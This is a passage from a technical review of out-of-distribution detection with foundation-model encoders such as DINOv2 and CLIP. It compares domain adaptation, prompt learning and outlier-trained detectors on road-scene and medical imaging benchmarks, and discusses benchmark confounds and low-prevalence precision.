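| DINOv3, small | 640 | 10.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |

DINOv3 was better than DINOv2 at the highest resolution and much worse at the others. De Martino and colleagues attribute this to DINOv3's patches, which are 16 pixels wide instead of 14, making the grid coarser. A two-pixel difference seems too small to explain DINOv3's fall from 56.8% to 10.6%, since DINOv2 lost only about four points over the same range. DINOv3's features may work less well on small images, but nobody has tested that separately. DINOv3 was also slower than the fastest DINOv2 version because it became numerically unstable with the 16-bit arithmetic that DINOv2 used.

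Other detectors differ widely in speed. VL-Anomaly processed 6.7 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, compared with 8.3 for the same system without text. The smallest Dinomaly took 19 milliseconds per image and used 38 megabytes of memory on an Intel i5 processor. PaDiM took 24 seconds per image with the largest convolutional encoder and 45 milliseconds with the smallest.

For PixOOD, the small DINOv2 at 896 pixels is the best compromise in the table because it exceeds the target speed without losing accuracy. Reducing the image further saves time but makes distant objects harder to detect. At 640 pixels, the box that was 12 pixels wide at 50 metres shrinks to fewer than four pixels, about a quarter of the width of one patch.

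## Does adapting the model to the domain close the remaining gap?

Most of the detectors described so far leave the encoder unchanged, and many of their weakest results were on new content, such as unseen diseases and small obstacles. A general-purpose encoder may give little weight to the details that matter in one hospital or on one road, so further training could help. Researchers have tried four remedies, which differ mainly in the images they need.

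| Remedy | Images needed | What the training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Many labelled familiar images | The encoder |
| Prompt learning | About 50 labelled familiar images per class | The prompts |
| A few real outliers | 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans | A small classifier on frozen features |
| Artificial outliers | Labelled road scenes, and cut-out objects to paste into them | A decoder and a small module on a frozen encoder |

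### Fine-tuning on familiar images

Earlier results on fine-tuning are mixed. Fort and colleagues relied on it to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whereas Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that it helped on five smaller datasets but hurt when ImageNet was the reference set. Zhao and colleagues trained DINOv2 to classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes and then scored new images with kNN. Detection got worse on three of their four OOD sets. The table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

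| OOD set | Frozen DINOv2 | Plain fine-tuning | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Places | 42.8 | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| SUN (scenes) | 36.0 | 36.4 | 17.4 |
| Textures | 35.3 | 28.0 | 18.6 |

The harm is small. Two of the three losses are below half a point, and the gain on textures slightly improves the average, from 29.3% to 28.3%. Fine-tuning also raised classification accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0%, so a model can get clearly better at its own task without getting much better at detecting out-of-distribution images.

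Zhao and colleagues think that 1,000 classes make the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar too complicated to learn all at once. Their answer is a mixture of experts, which divides the classes among several specialised copies of the encoder's last block:

1. They group the classes using WordNet's hierarchy of meanings, then adjust the groups by clustering the classes' average feature vectors.
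2. They copy the last transformer block once for each group. Each copy is an expert.
3. A router, which is a single linear layer, reads the class token and sends the whole image to one expert.
4. Each expert learns to classify the classes in its own group, plus one extra class for everything outside it.

The extra class may matter a good deal because it trains every expert to reject images without requiring OOD examples. Zhao and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

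They also use a form of Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, and blends the labels in the same proportion. Their version keeps λ close to 1 for classes that the model already recognises well, so those images hardly change, and blends more evenly for difficult classes. The experts alone lowered the average FPR95 to 22.6%, Mixup alone to 23.9%, and the two together to 17.0%. (The four results in the table average 15.8%, so one of the published figures must be wrong.)

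Mixup worked only with a penalty on long feature vectors. Without the penalty, FPR95 rose to 30.4%, which is worse than not training. This fits the earlier evidence that training a classifier lengthens its feature vectors for reasons that have little to do with what an image shows.

The gains are substantial, but the four test sets are fairly easy. Zhao and colleagues tested frozen encoders on NINCO and ImageNet-O, whose images are closer to ImageNet's classes, but did not report results for the mixture on either.

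### Directions that training discards

A medical classifier usually learns from a single kind of image, so it tends to discard what all its training images have in common. Training concentrates the variation in its features on the few directions that separate the classes, an effect that Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) call domain-sensitivity collapse in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. With C classes, the class averages span at most C − 1 directions.

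Yang and colleagues measure the collapse by the effective rank. With pᵢ as the share of the total variance along direction i, it is

r = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which is roughly the number of directions in use. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. After training on six types of colon tissue, its effective rank was 5.2.

A Mahalanobis distance cannot fully correct for this. In the earlier two-feature example, it flagged the image at (0, 0.5) because familiar images hardly vary in the second direction. After a collapse, an unfamiliar image also hardly differs from familiar ones in that direction. If it lands at (0, 0.005) and the covariance has a shrinkage constant of 0.01, its squared distance is at most 0.0025.

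Collapse does not explain everything. The network trained on photographs of rocks had an effective rank of 308, so it had barely collapsed, but its Mahalanobis detector still had to flag 47% of ordinary rock photographs to catch 95% of images from other domains. A network trained on kidney tissue had an effective rank of only 5.3, yet its detector had to flag only 4% of ordinary kidney images.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues use a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher while they train the classifier. They take the teacher's feature vector u(x), subtract the average μ over all training images, and remove the directions in which the class averages differ:

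u_dom(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ)

Here P projects onto the directions between classes. A small extra network h then has to predict this residual from the classifier's own features z, and the training loss becomes

L = L_class + λ · [1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x))]

with λ = 1. The classifier can do well on the second term only if it keeps information that the labels do not require. After training, the teacher and the extra network go, so the finished classifier runs at the same speed as before.

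Subtracting μ removes what all the training images share, so the classifier never directly learns what tissue slides have in common. It learns how slides differ from one another, for example in staining. The hope is that images from elsewhere also differ along those directions.

The next table gives FPR95 for a Mahalanobis detector, which in this study is the percentage of ordinary images the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The first two columns of figures are averages over eight datasets, including satellite images and food as well as the two kinds of tissue.

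| Encoder | Other domains | Unseen classes | Unseen colon tissue | Unseen kidney tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.4 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.9 | 68.7 | 37.2 | 87.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned with teacher | 21.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 68.4 | 40.6 | 91.3 |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | 15.6 | 63.2 | 26.4 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning made DINOv2 better at detecting unseen classes but much worse at detecting images from other domains. On colon tissue, the frozen encoder's AUROC was only 28.6%, which means it usually scored the withheld tissue types as more familiar than the known ones. Training with labels improved this result by helping the encoder learn which differences between tissues matter, and adding the teacher improved it further. Neither made much difference on kidney tissue.

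These averages come from the results for the individual datasets. The paper's summary table shows larger reductions for ResNet-50, from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on unseen classes. With kNN, where the two sets of figures agree, the teacher lowered FPR95 from 35.0% to 22.7% on other domains, but only from 70.3% to 68.4% on unseen classes. Yang and colleagues call detecting unseen classes within one domain "largely unsolved".

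The other domains in these tests were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays, all far shifts from tissue slides. Nobody has tested whether the teacher also helps a classifier detect images from a new scanner. It might, since training on a narrow task seems to have removed the information needed for this in OpenMIBOOD too.

### Learning prompts from 50 images per class

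A hospital with only a few labelled images can leave a medical VLM's encoders frozen and train its prompts instead. CoOp replaces the hand-written words around a class name with vectors learned from the labelled images. LoCoOp learns these vectors too, and also uses background patches that do not match the image's own class as stand-ins for unfamiliar content. It trains the prompts so that these patches match no class in particular. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the labelled images and compares new images with them.

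Ju and colleagues tested these methods with 50 images per class, on the same eye, chest and tissue images they used to test their zero-shot scorers. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent, first for semantic shift (unseen diseases) and then for covariate shift.

| Method | FLAIR, eyes | UniMedCLIP, chest | QuiltNet, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 70.3 / 45.6 | 76.4 / 83.5 | 67.2 / 55.6 |
| LoCoOp | 72.6 / 52.3 | 74.5 / 71.2 | 55.6 / 57.2 |
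| Tip-Adapter | 68.9 / 50.6 | 72.5 / 80.4 | 61.3 / 40.1 |
| LoCoOp with full hierarchy | 74.1 / 62.4 | 77.9 / 82.9 | 69.5 / 49.9 |

LoCoOp with hierarchical prompts detected unseen diseases best in all three fields, with AUROCs between 69.5% and 77.9%, about seven points higher than the same hierarchy without training. Much of the gain comes from prompt learning itself, since plain CoOp scored only 1.5 to 3.8 points lower.

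The tissue gain is doubtful because the paper's chart and table give different scores for QuiltNet before training. If the chart's 74.4% is right, training lowered its score.

Training also lowered the score of FLAIR's hierarchical prompts on ultra-wide-field photographs of the eye, from 87.7% to 62.4%. Prompts that have become better at recognising a disease may match these photographs better too, which would help diagnosis but make it harder to detect that the images came from a different camera.

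Ju and colleagues found that the number of training images hardly mattered for FLAIR with LoCoOp and hierarchical prompts. This helps small hospitals, which may have few images to train on, but it also suggests that collecting more in-distribution images would not improve the method much.

### Twenty unfamiliar scans

All the training so far used only familiar images. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) add a few unfamiliar ones. Their detector, RF-Deep, flags unfamiliar scans for a model that outlines lung tumours on three-dimensional CT scans. The model's encoder was trained first on 10,432 unlabelled CT scans and then, together with a decoder, on 317 lung-cancer scans with outlined tumours, after which it stays frozen.

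To check a new scan, RF-Deep first uses the model to mark suspected tumours. It cuts out four cubes around the marked areas, each 128 millimetres wide, and averages the encoder's features over each cube at five stages of the network, which gives 1,488 numbers per cube. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, then scores each cube, and the scan's score is the average of the cube scores.

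The method depends on the model making mistakes. On most unfamiliar scans, the model confidently outlines something that is not a lung tumour, and RF-Deep examines the outlined region. If the model outlines nothing, the user can treat the empty result as a warning. The result was empty for about a third of the kidney and pancreas scans but for fewer than 3 of 98 lung-cancer scans.

The table gives AUROC in percent from the 2026 journal version. The maximum logit is the segmentation model's raw score, averaged over the predicted tumour. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same features as RF-Deep but no outliers. For the last column, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left the tested dataset out of training and used the other three as outliers.

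| Test scans | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep | RF-Deep, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lung | 88.8 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 91.2 |
| Chest scans, COVID-19 negative | 89.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| Kidney cancer | 95.9 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Healthy pancreas | 93.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Nearly all far-shift scans, which show another part of the body, were detected without using any outliers. Outliers helped mainly on chest scans. At the threshold that accepts 95% of lung-cancer scans, RF-Deep wrongly accepted 15.2% of the scans with blood clots, compared with 45.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. Using more than about 20 scans of each kind improved the results little.

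This comparison also helps to explain why distances miss diseases. A linear classifier on the same features, trained with the same outliers, reached 92.8% on blood clots and 92.4% on the COVID-19-negative scans. The features therefore already contained the evidence, but the Mahalanobis distance did not single out the relevant directions. The forest scored three points higher than the linear classifier on blood clots and one point higher on the COVID-19-negative scans. Placing the cubes around supposed tumours instead of at random raised the blood-clot result by about two points.

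In the main test, however, the training and test outliers came from the same dataset. They showed different patients but the same disease, and they shared any peculiarities of the hospitals that made the scans. When the tested dataset was left out of training, RF-Deep's lead over the maximum logit, which needs no outliers, shrank to 2.4 points on blood clots and 1.7 on the COVID-19-negative scans, well within the paper's margins of error.

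Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested whether the forest merely detects how a scan was made. They withheld one group of lung-cancer scans at a time from training, then measured how often the combined forests wrongly flagged the withheld scans. The forests wrongly flagged 1.3% of scans from GE machines and 2.5% from Siemens machines, but 42.7% of scans made with one group of reconstruction settings, which control how sharp or smooth a CT image looks. The researchers attribute the high rate to other differences that happened to accompany those settings. Whatever the cause, a hospital that changed its image processing could get many false alarms.

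### Objects pasted into street scenes

Developers of driving systems can create artificial outliers. In *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024) cut objects out of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes scenes. They first train a decoder on a frozen DINOv2 to assign each pixel one of the known classes. Then they freeze the decoder too and use the pasted objects to train only a small module, UEM, which increases the parameter count by less than 1%.

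UEM estimates how well a pixel fits the pasted objects, p_out, and how well it fits ordinary scenes in general, p_in. With F_k as the decoder's raw score for known class k, the novelty score is

S = log p_out − log p_in − max_k F_k

The first two terms form a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more the pixel looks like an outlier than an ordinary pixel. Suppose an oddly lit patch of road and a cardboard box both fit their best known class poorly, with F = 2, so the decoder alone cannot separate them. If the log-ratio is −4 for the road and +3 for the box, their scores are −6 and 1, and only the box stands out.

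On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the known-class score alone reached an average precision (AP) of 15.0%, compared with 63.5% for p_out alone and 79.0% for the full score. FPR95, here the share of ordinary pixels flagged, fell from 40.7% to 1.6%. However, the starting point was weak. Without using any outliers, PixOOD's unified version reached an AP of 69.4% on this dataset, although it used a larger DINOv2.

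The encoder also mattered. The full score reached 43.5% with a Swin Transformer in place of DINOv2, and 55.8% with CLIP. Nayal and colleagues therefore tested whether DINOv2 was enough on its own by using it in PEBAL and RbA, two older methods that also learn from outliers but do so by retraining parts of the segmentation network. Each cell shows AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | Road Anomaly, original network | Road Anomaly, DINOv2 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, original network | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, DINOv2 |
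|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 45.1 / 44.6 | 93.0 / 7.1 | 58.8 / 4.8 | 51.1 / 2.9 |
| RbA | 85.4 / 6.9 | 89.4 / 11.0 | 70.8 / 6.3 | 49.8 / 4.6 |
| UEM | – | 92.9 / 9.0 | – | 79.0 / 1.6 |

On the large, odd objects of Road Anomaly, DINOv2 more than doubled PEBAL's AP and put it level with UEM. On small obstacles, however, both older methods, PEBAL and RbA, lost AP with DINOv2. RbA lost 21 points, probably because its score was designed for a network that predicts whole objects instead of single pixels. The older methods also became worse at recognising the known classes, and Nayal and colleagues found that this decline was more severe with DINOv2. UEM avoids it by leaving the original network unchanged.

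Fine-tuning all of DINOv2, rather than freezing it, can also produce a robust segmentation model for driving. In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) attached a simple decoder to DINOv2, fine-tuned the entire model on Cityscapes, and beat more complicated entries. The challenge tests how accurate and well calibrated a model stays when conditions change, and how it handles unknown objects (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*). The win doesn't show that a frozen DINOv2 would have been worse at finding unknown objects.

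### Is the unknown still unknown?

One objection to training a detector on outliers is that it is supposed to catch what nobody foresaw, and each example gives it some advance knowledge of what should be unknown. Vojíř and colleagues trained PixOOD without outliers for this reason.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan reply that hospitals can foresee many of their failures. For example, a filing system may send an abdominal scan to the lung software, or an inflammation may look like a tumour. They present RF-Deep as a filter for such cases and do not claim that it detects arbitrary shifts. Training outliers that resemble the later ones are an advantage for that purpose, and a hospital can add new examples as it meets new failures. The reply seems right for foreseeable failures, but it does not address diseases that nobody anticipated.

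The average of RF-Deep's forests reached an AUROC of 94.7% on scans of patients with COVID-19 and 97.3% on scans of patients with breast cancer, neither of which was in its training data. The breast-cancer result is little evidence that training with outliers helped, since the Mahalanobis distance reached 96.4% without them. On COVID-19 the Mahalanobis distance reached only 71.2%, so the outliers seem to have helped a great deal. But these scans come from the same imaging archive as the COVID-19-negative scans in the training set, and the forest may partly have recognised the archive.

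UEM's score offers a better defence because its last term does not depend on the pasted objects. An object unlike anything in COCO can still score high if it fits none of the known classes. It is hard to tell from the benchmarks how often this happens. COCO includes cows, horses and elephants, and Road Anomaly has animals among its unknown objects, so UEM may have been trained on some of the same kinds of animals. The lost cargo and other debris in Fishyscapes Lost and Found overlap less with COCO, which makes the gain there more convincing. Nayal and colleagues leave the effect of using a different source of outliers to later work.

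Small findings remain difficult to detect even when the detector is trained with outliers. When the segmentation model had marked less than about 4.3 cubic centimetres of supposed tumour, RF-Deep missed 64% of the COVID-19 scans and 9 of the 13 breast-cancer scans. The averaged forests missed 69% of the blood-clot scans below this volume, while a forest trained specifically on blood clots missed 6%.

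## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Researchers build most of these benchmarks from existing image datasets, and how they combine the datasets can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the shift they want to study. The encoder may also have seen the supposedly unfamiliar images during pretraining.

### Images seen in pretraining

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) list the datasets behind the encoder's 142 million training images. They used a few datasets unchanged, but for most of the rest they searched a huge pool of web images for similar images and trained on those instead.

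| Source dataset | What entered DINOv2's training set |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | All 14.2 million images, plus 56.8 million lookalikes |
| ImageNet-1k, training images | 41.0 million lookalikes |
| Cityscapes, training images | 1 million lookalikes of its 2,975 images |
| Mapillary street-level sequences | All 1.4 million images |
| Describable Textures | 1 million lookalikes |

ImageNet-22k and the lookalikes of the two ImageNet sets make up 79% of the total. The list contains no medical dataset.

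In their check for leaked test data, Keser and colleagues write that both Cityscapes and ACDC belong to DINOv2's training set. But according to the published list of DINOv2's training data, Cityscapes images were used only as queries to find similar web images, and ACDC was not used at all. Oquab and colleagues also discarded web images that closely resembled the training or test images of their evaluation datasets, which include Cityscapes. DINOv2 therefore learned from about a million scenes like those in Cityscapes, but probably not from Cityscapes itself.

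The evidence that the test images were not used in training is stronger for Grounding DINO, whose training sets are public and include none of the test sets. CLIP's 400 million training images are private, so Keser and colleagues can argue only that frames from a calibrated car camera look unlike ordinary web pictures. This makes it unlikely that CLIP was trained on the test images, but does not rule it out.

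When ImageNet is the reference set, DINOv2's training data does overlap with the test data. ImageNet-O consists of ImageNet-22k images from outside the 1,000 familiar classes, so DINOv2 has trained on the images it is supposed to flag as unfamiliar. This is another reason to be cautious about the 8.9% error rate that Zhao and colleagues reported for NINCO and ImageNet-O.

Images like those in the encoder's training data can still count as OOD, because Keser and colleagues define novelty relative to the training set of the system they want to protect. A segmentation network trained only on German streets may fail on an Indian one, even if the encoder was trained on many Indian streets. An encoder trained on many kinds of scene may be better at telling them apart, which is a large part of the reason for using a foundation model.

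The definition is sound, but tests built from old image collections cannot measure how well a detector would handle a new implant or a newly invented type of scanner, both of which will be missing from every pretraining set.

Training on similar images doesn't guarantee good detection either. In Zhao and colleagues' test, frozen DINOv2 accepted 35.3% of the texture images as in-distribution, although its training data included a million images retrieved for their similarity to that dataset. It accepted only 3.0% of the iNaturalist images, for which no similar images had been retrieved, though its training data also included ImageNet-22k, which has many plants and animals.

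### Brain scans from two collections

A detector can separate two collections of images by a shortcut, which is a difference unrelated to the change under test. CLASP's brain MRI test may contain one.

Islam and colleagues fitted CLASP to 848 scans of healthy brains from OASIS-3. They tested it on 181 more OASIS-3 scans and 1,125 BraTS scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Using UniMedCLIP as its encoder, CLASP separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.97%, while a plain Mahalanobis distance on the same encoder's features reached only 51.6%.

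The scans differ in source and processing as well as in tumours. OpenMIBOOD uses the same two collections, and its supplement says that Gutbrod and colleagues resampled the OASIS-3 scans and removed the skulls with a program called HD-BET. The BraTS scans had already been resampled and had their skulls removed. A different skull-removal program could leave a slightly different edge around every brain, with or without a tumour. Islam and colleagues describe no step to remove such differences.

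Results from two rival methods, which choose encoder layers by entropy, add to the suspicion. With UniMedCLIP they scored 11.5% and 15.2%, which means they separated the groups but classified the tumour scans as the familiar ones. Rai and colleagues, who introduced the second method, had reported 100% with the same encoder on OpenMIBOOD's brain near-shifts, which include BraTS. If both results are right, the scores may depend heavily on details of preparation.

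The 51.6% is doubtful. Every other method's FPR95 in this test is a multiple of 2.5 points, which fits 40 familiar scans but is impossible with 181. The other methods may have been tested on fewer scans than CLASP, so the 48-point gap does not reliably measure CLASP's advantage.

CLASP's 99.97% score is relevant if a hospital wants to filter out misdirected files, since that filter should catch scans from elsewhere, whatever makes them different. But the score is weak evidence that CLASP would flag the hospital's next tumour patient, whose images will come from the hospital's own scanner and be processed by its own software.

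CLASP combines nine slices from each scan, and some slices from BraTS presumably contain no tumour. Testing the slices separately could settle whether CLASP flags these scans mainly because of the tumour. If it flagged the tumour-free slices as readily as the others, the tumour could not be the main reason.

Gutbrod and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts in OpenMIBOOD. They realigned the scans from one machine that stored its images in a different orientation, left out four groups of low-quality stroke scans, and cropped the black borders from surgery videos. These steps remove differences that a person can see, but subtler differences, such as those between scanners, can remain.

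### The box or the street

The same doubt applies to Lost and Found, whose images Keser and colleagues use as unfamiliar scenes. Shoeb and colleagues consider a filtered version of the dataset a good match for Cityscapes in lighting, camera settings and location. But it was recorded separately, so a whole-image detector might still respond to the street instead of the object lying on it.

Bravo-Synobj is a rough control because its new objects appear in original Cityscapes scenes. The table compares the two sets by their average cosine similarity to the reference images. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted, and AUROC is also given as a percentage.

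| Encoder | FPR95, Lost and Found | FPR95, Bravo-Synobj | AUROC, Lost and Found | AUROC, Bravo-Synobj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50x64) | 24 | 54 | 94 | 93 |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 49 | 64 | 81 | 82 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 30 | 73 | 90 | 79 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 47 | 83 | 88 | 60 |

All eight encoders in the paper's main comparison missed more images when the street stayed the same, by 12 to 43 points. For DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, the AUROC also fell sharply, so part of their success on Lost and Found probably came from differences between streets. The evidence for this is weaker for CLIP and DINO, whose AUROC barely changed.

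The control is imperfect because the painted objects may be harder to spot than real ones, or easier if the image generator left traces.

Photographs of the same Lost and Found streets without objects on them would make a better control. If a detector flagged the empty streets as often as the ones with objects, its score would have little to do with hazards. Keser and colleagues had this kind of control only for weather, in the ACDC tests.

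Detectors that score individual pixels give the best evidence that benchmark scores reflect the objects and not just differences in the camera or the street. If such a difference raises the score of the whole road, it does not help to separate a box from the asphalt around it. PixOOD's average precision of 85.1% on Lost and Found must therefore come largely from the objects.

Pixel detectors have the opposite weakness, because changes in the street scene can make an unknown object hard to distinguish. Shoeb and colleagues list results for Embedding Density, an older method that models the distribution of a network's familiar features. To catch 95% of the unknown pixels, it had to flag 10.4% of the ordinary pixels in Lost and Found, but 46.4% in a second dataset that includes night and snow scenes.

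Lost and Found also has little variety for its size. The filtered version contains 1,709 unknown objects from only seven categories, which cover very few of the kinds of object that can fall off a lorry.

### New tumours mixed with new scanners

In OpenMIBOOD's near-shift tissue group, only two of the seven sets, neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma, change the tumour type alone. The other five also change the scanner or the staining, and some of the tissue comes from dogs.

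This mixture makes the average hard to interpret. Imagine a detector that recognises every change of scanner or staining perfectly but can only guess when the tumour type alone changes. Its average AUROC would be

(5 × 100% + 2 × 50%) / 7 = 85.7%

MaRS averaged 83.4% on this group and CLASP averaged 87.5% with UniMedCLIP, but neither average is good evidence that the detector recognises a new cancer. CLASP, for example, could reach its average with perfect scores on the five mixed sets and only 56.4% on the other two.

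Gutbrod and colleagues attribute much of MDSEns's strong performance to covariate shift. The tuning may make the imbalance worse, because they chose the methods' settings for each benchmark using validation images pooled from all the near-shift sets. Most of the tissue sets involve a new scanner or stain, so this procedure tends to favor settings that detect scanners and stains.

A high near-shift average does not establish that a detector will flag unfamiliar cancers on slides from a laboratory's own scanner. To judge that, the laboratory needs separate results for each dataset in the group. OpenMIBOOD provides them, but they are missing from the published CLASP results. Mixed groups are still relevant to practice, because unfamiliar tumours often reach a laboratory on slides from another hospital, and flagging those slides is useful even if the detector is responding to how they were made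 rather than to the tumour.

### One thousand scans

Even an accurate score can be misleading when novel images are rare. With UniMedCLIP and two prompts, CLASP had an FPR95 of 85% for unseen findings, with OOD as the positive class. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays and 20 of them show a finding that is missing from the reference set. At that rate, CLASP would flag 833 of the 980 familiar X-rays in order to catch 19 of the 20 novel ones.

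Staff would then have to check 852 flagged X-rays. Of these, 2.2% would be novel, compared with 2% of all the X-rays. Picking 852 X-rays at random would catch about 17 of the 20 novel ones.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the share of images that are novel (π), the share of novel images flagged (t) and the share of familiar images flagged (f).

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

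The next table applies the formula to three of CLASP's results with UniMedCLIP. Each calculation uses 1,000 images, including 20 novel ones, 19 of which are caught.

| What is novel | FPR95 (%) | Familiar images flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen findings on chest X-rays | 85.0 | 833 | 2.2% |
| New tumour types, mostly with a new scanner or stain | 30.9 | 303 | 5.9% |
| Chest X-rays of children | 0.2 | 2 | About 90% |

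The tissue result in the middle row has an AUROC of 87.5%, but it means 16 false alarms for every correct one. FPR95 would have to be below 2% for half the alarms to be correct.

A hospital could reduce the workload by accepting a lower detection rate. If it allowed false alarms on only 5% of familiar images, it would get 49 false alarms, a bearable number. But at that setting, MDSEns accepted as familiar about 85% of the crops that differed only in tumour type, so it would miss about 17 of every 20 novel images.

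Averaging novelty scores across images works better for some shifts. A new scanner affects every image it produces, so staff could compare the average score of a day's scans with the usual level. Random variation between patients largely cancels out, so even a weak signal may become clear. The method does not help with 20 unusual patients scattered among 1,000.

Benchmarks can make rare-event detection look easier than it is because they often contain more novel images than familiar ones, the reverse of what a hospital sees. In OpenMIBOOD, the average shifted tissue set has 24 times as many images as the familiar test set, and the ratio for surgery is 59 to 1. If novel images are the positive class, random guessing would give an average precision of about 96% on the average tissue set, but 2% in the hospital example.

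Gutbrod and colleagues point out that clinics mostly see familiar images. Their main results therefore use the harmonic mean of the average precision for novel images and for familiar ones, so a method scores well only if both values are high. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a hospital still has to redo the calculation with its own proportions of novel and familiar images.

### Is distance the right thing to measure?

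All these corrections leave the basic method in place, whereas Li and colleagues reject its premise. They argue that a feature-based detector asks whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images. The user wants to know whether the image comes from a different distribution, which is another question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it does are

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

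A density model of familiar images estimates only p(x | ID). It doesn't estimate p(x | OOD), the distribution of unfamiliar images, or how common unfamiliar images are.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct density of the familiar values, −2 and 2 are equally novel, although an unfamiliar value is far more likely to be near 2 than near −2. Scoring novelty by this density gives an AUROC of 85.5%.

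Ranking the values from low to high gives 92.1%, the best possible result. A Gaussian centred far below 0 produces almost exactly that ranking, so a very poor description of the familiar data makes a better detector than an accurate description does.

They found a similar conflict in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrices with the identity matrix, the model fit familiar images less and less well, but detection steadily improved.

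The medical results show the opposite. When Islam and colleagues ignored the correlations between features, CLASP's AUROC fell from 87.5% to 80.2% on near-shift tissue and by a similar amount on unseen chest findings. A better model of familiar images can therefore improve detection, although Bayes' rule does not guarantee it.

Road images fit the argument more closely because the best score depended on the encoder and the test set, and familiar images alone were not enough to choose it.

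Li and colleagues also divide a detector's errors by cause. They train a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do, and treat its remaining error as irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better. For the largest DINOv2, this error was still above 5% with ImageNet as the familiar images and ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar images from other classes, as the unfamiliar ones. The best of six practical detection scores did considerably worse than the linear classifier.

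Much of that gap came from directions in feature space that were irrelevant to the shift. Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet-trained networks and found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the principal directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, they needed the unfamiliar images to choose these directions, and directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images did not transfer to others. With one network, the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist images harder to detect.

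This explanation matches the medical evidence on new diseases. In RF-Deep's test on blood clots, for example, a linear classifier trained on outliers beat a Mahalanobis distance on the same features.

The argument is less persuasive for new scanners, because a Mahalanobis distance on frozen features already detects them well without any examples of the shift. The theory explains why distances miss many diseases, but it is not a reason to stop using them to detect new equipment.

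Li and colleagues would question flagging a scan from another hospital instead of building a model that can handle it. They show that the two aims can conflict. Training a classifier to be uncertain about outliers lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on images whose appearance had changed. A monitor with its own frozen encoder avoids this conflict because it does not change the classifier. It can also warn hospitals that use purchased software they cannot retrain.

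They recommend directly estimating the probability that an image comes from another distribution, which requires some assumption about what that distribution contains. One option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything unfamiliar, but they found that this works only when the training outliers resemble the ones that appear later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

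In driving, UEM's likelihood ratio comes closest to the recommendation. It uses pasted-in objects to represent unknown ones, which is a reasonable assumption for lost cargo, since lost cargo has much in common with other loose objects. A hospital can do something similar for diseases it has examples of. For a disease that resembles none of them, the hospital has no estimate of p(x | OOD), and distance from the familiar images is still the best available substitute.
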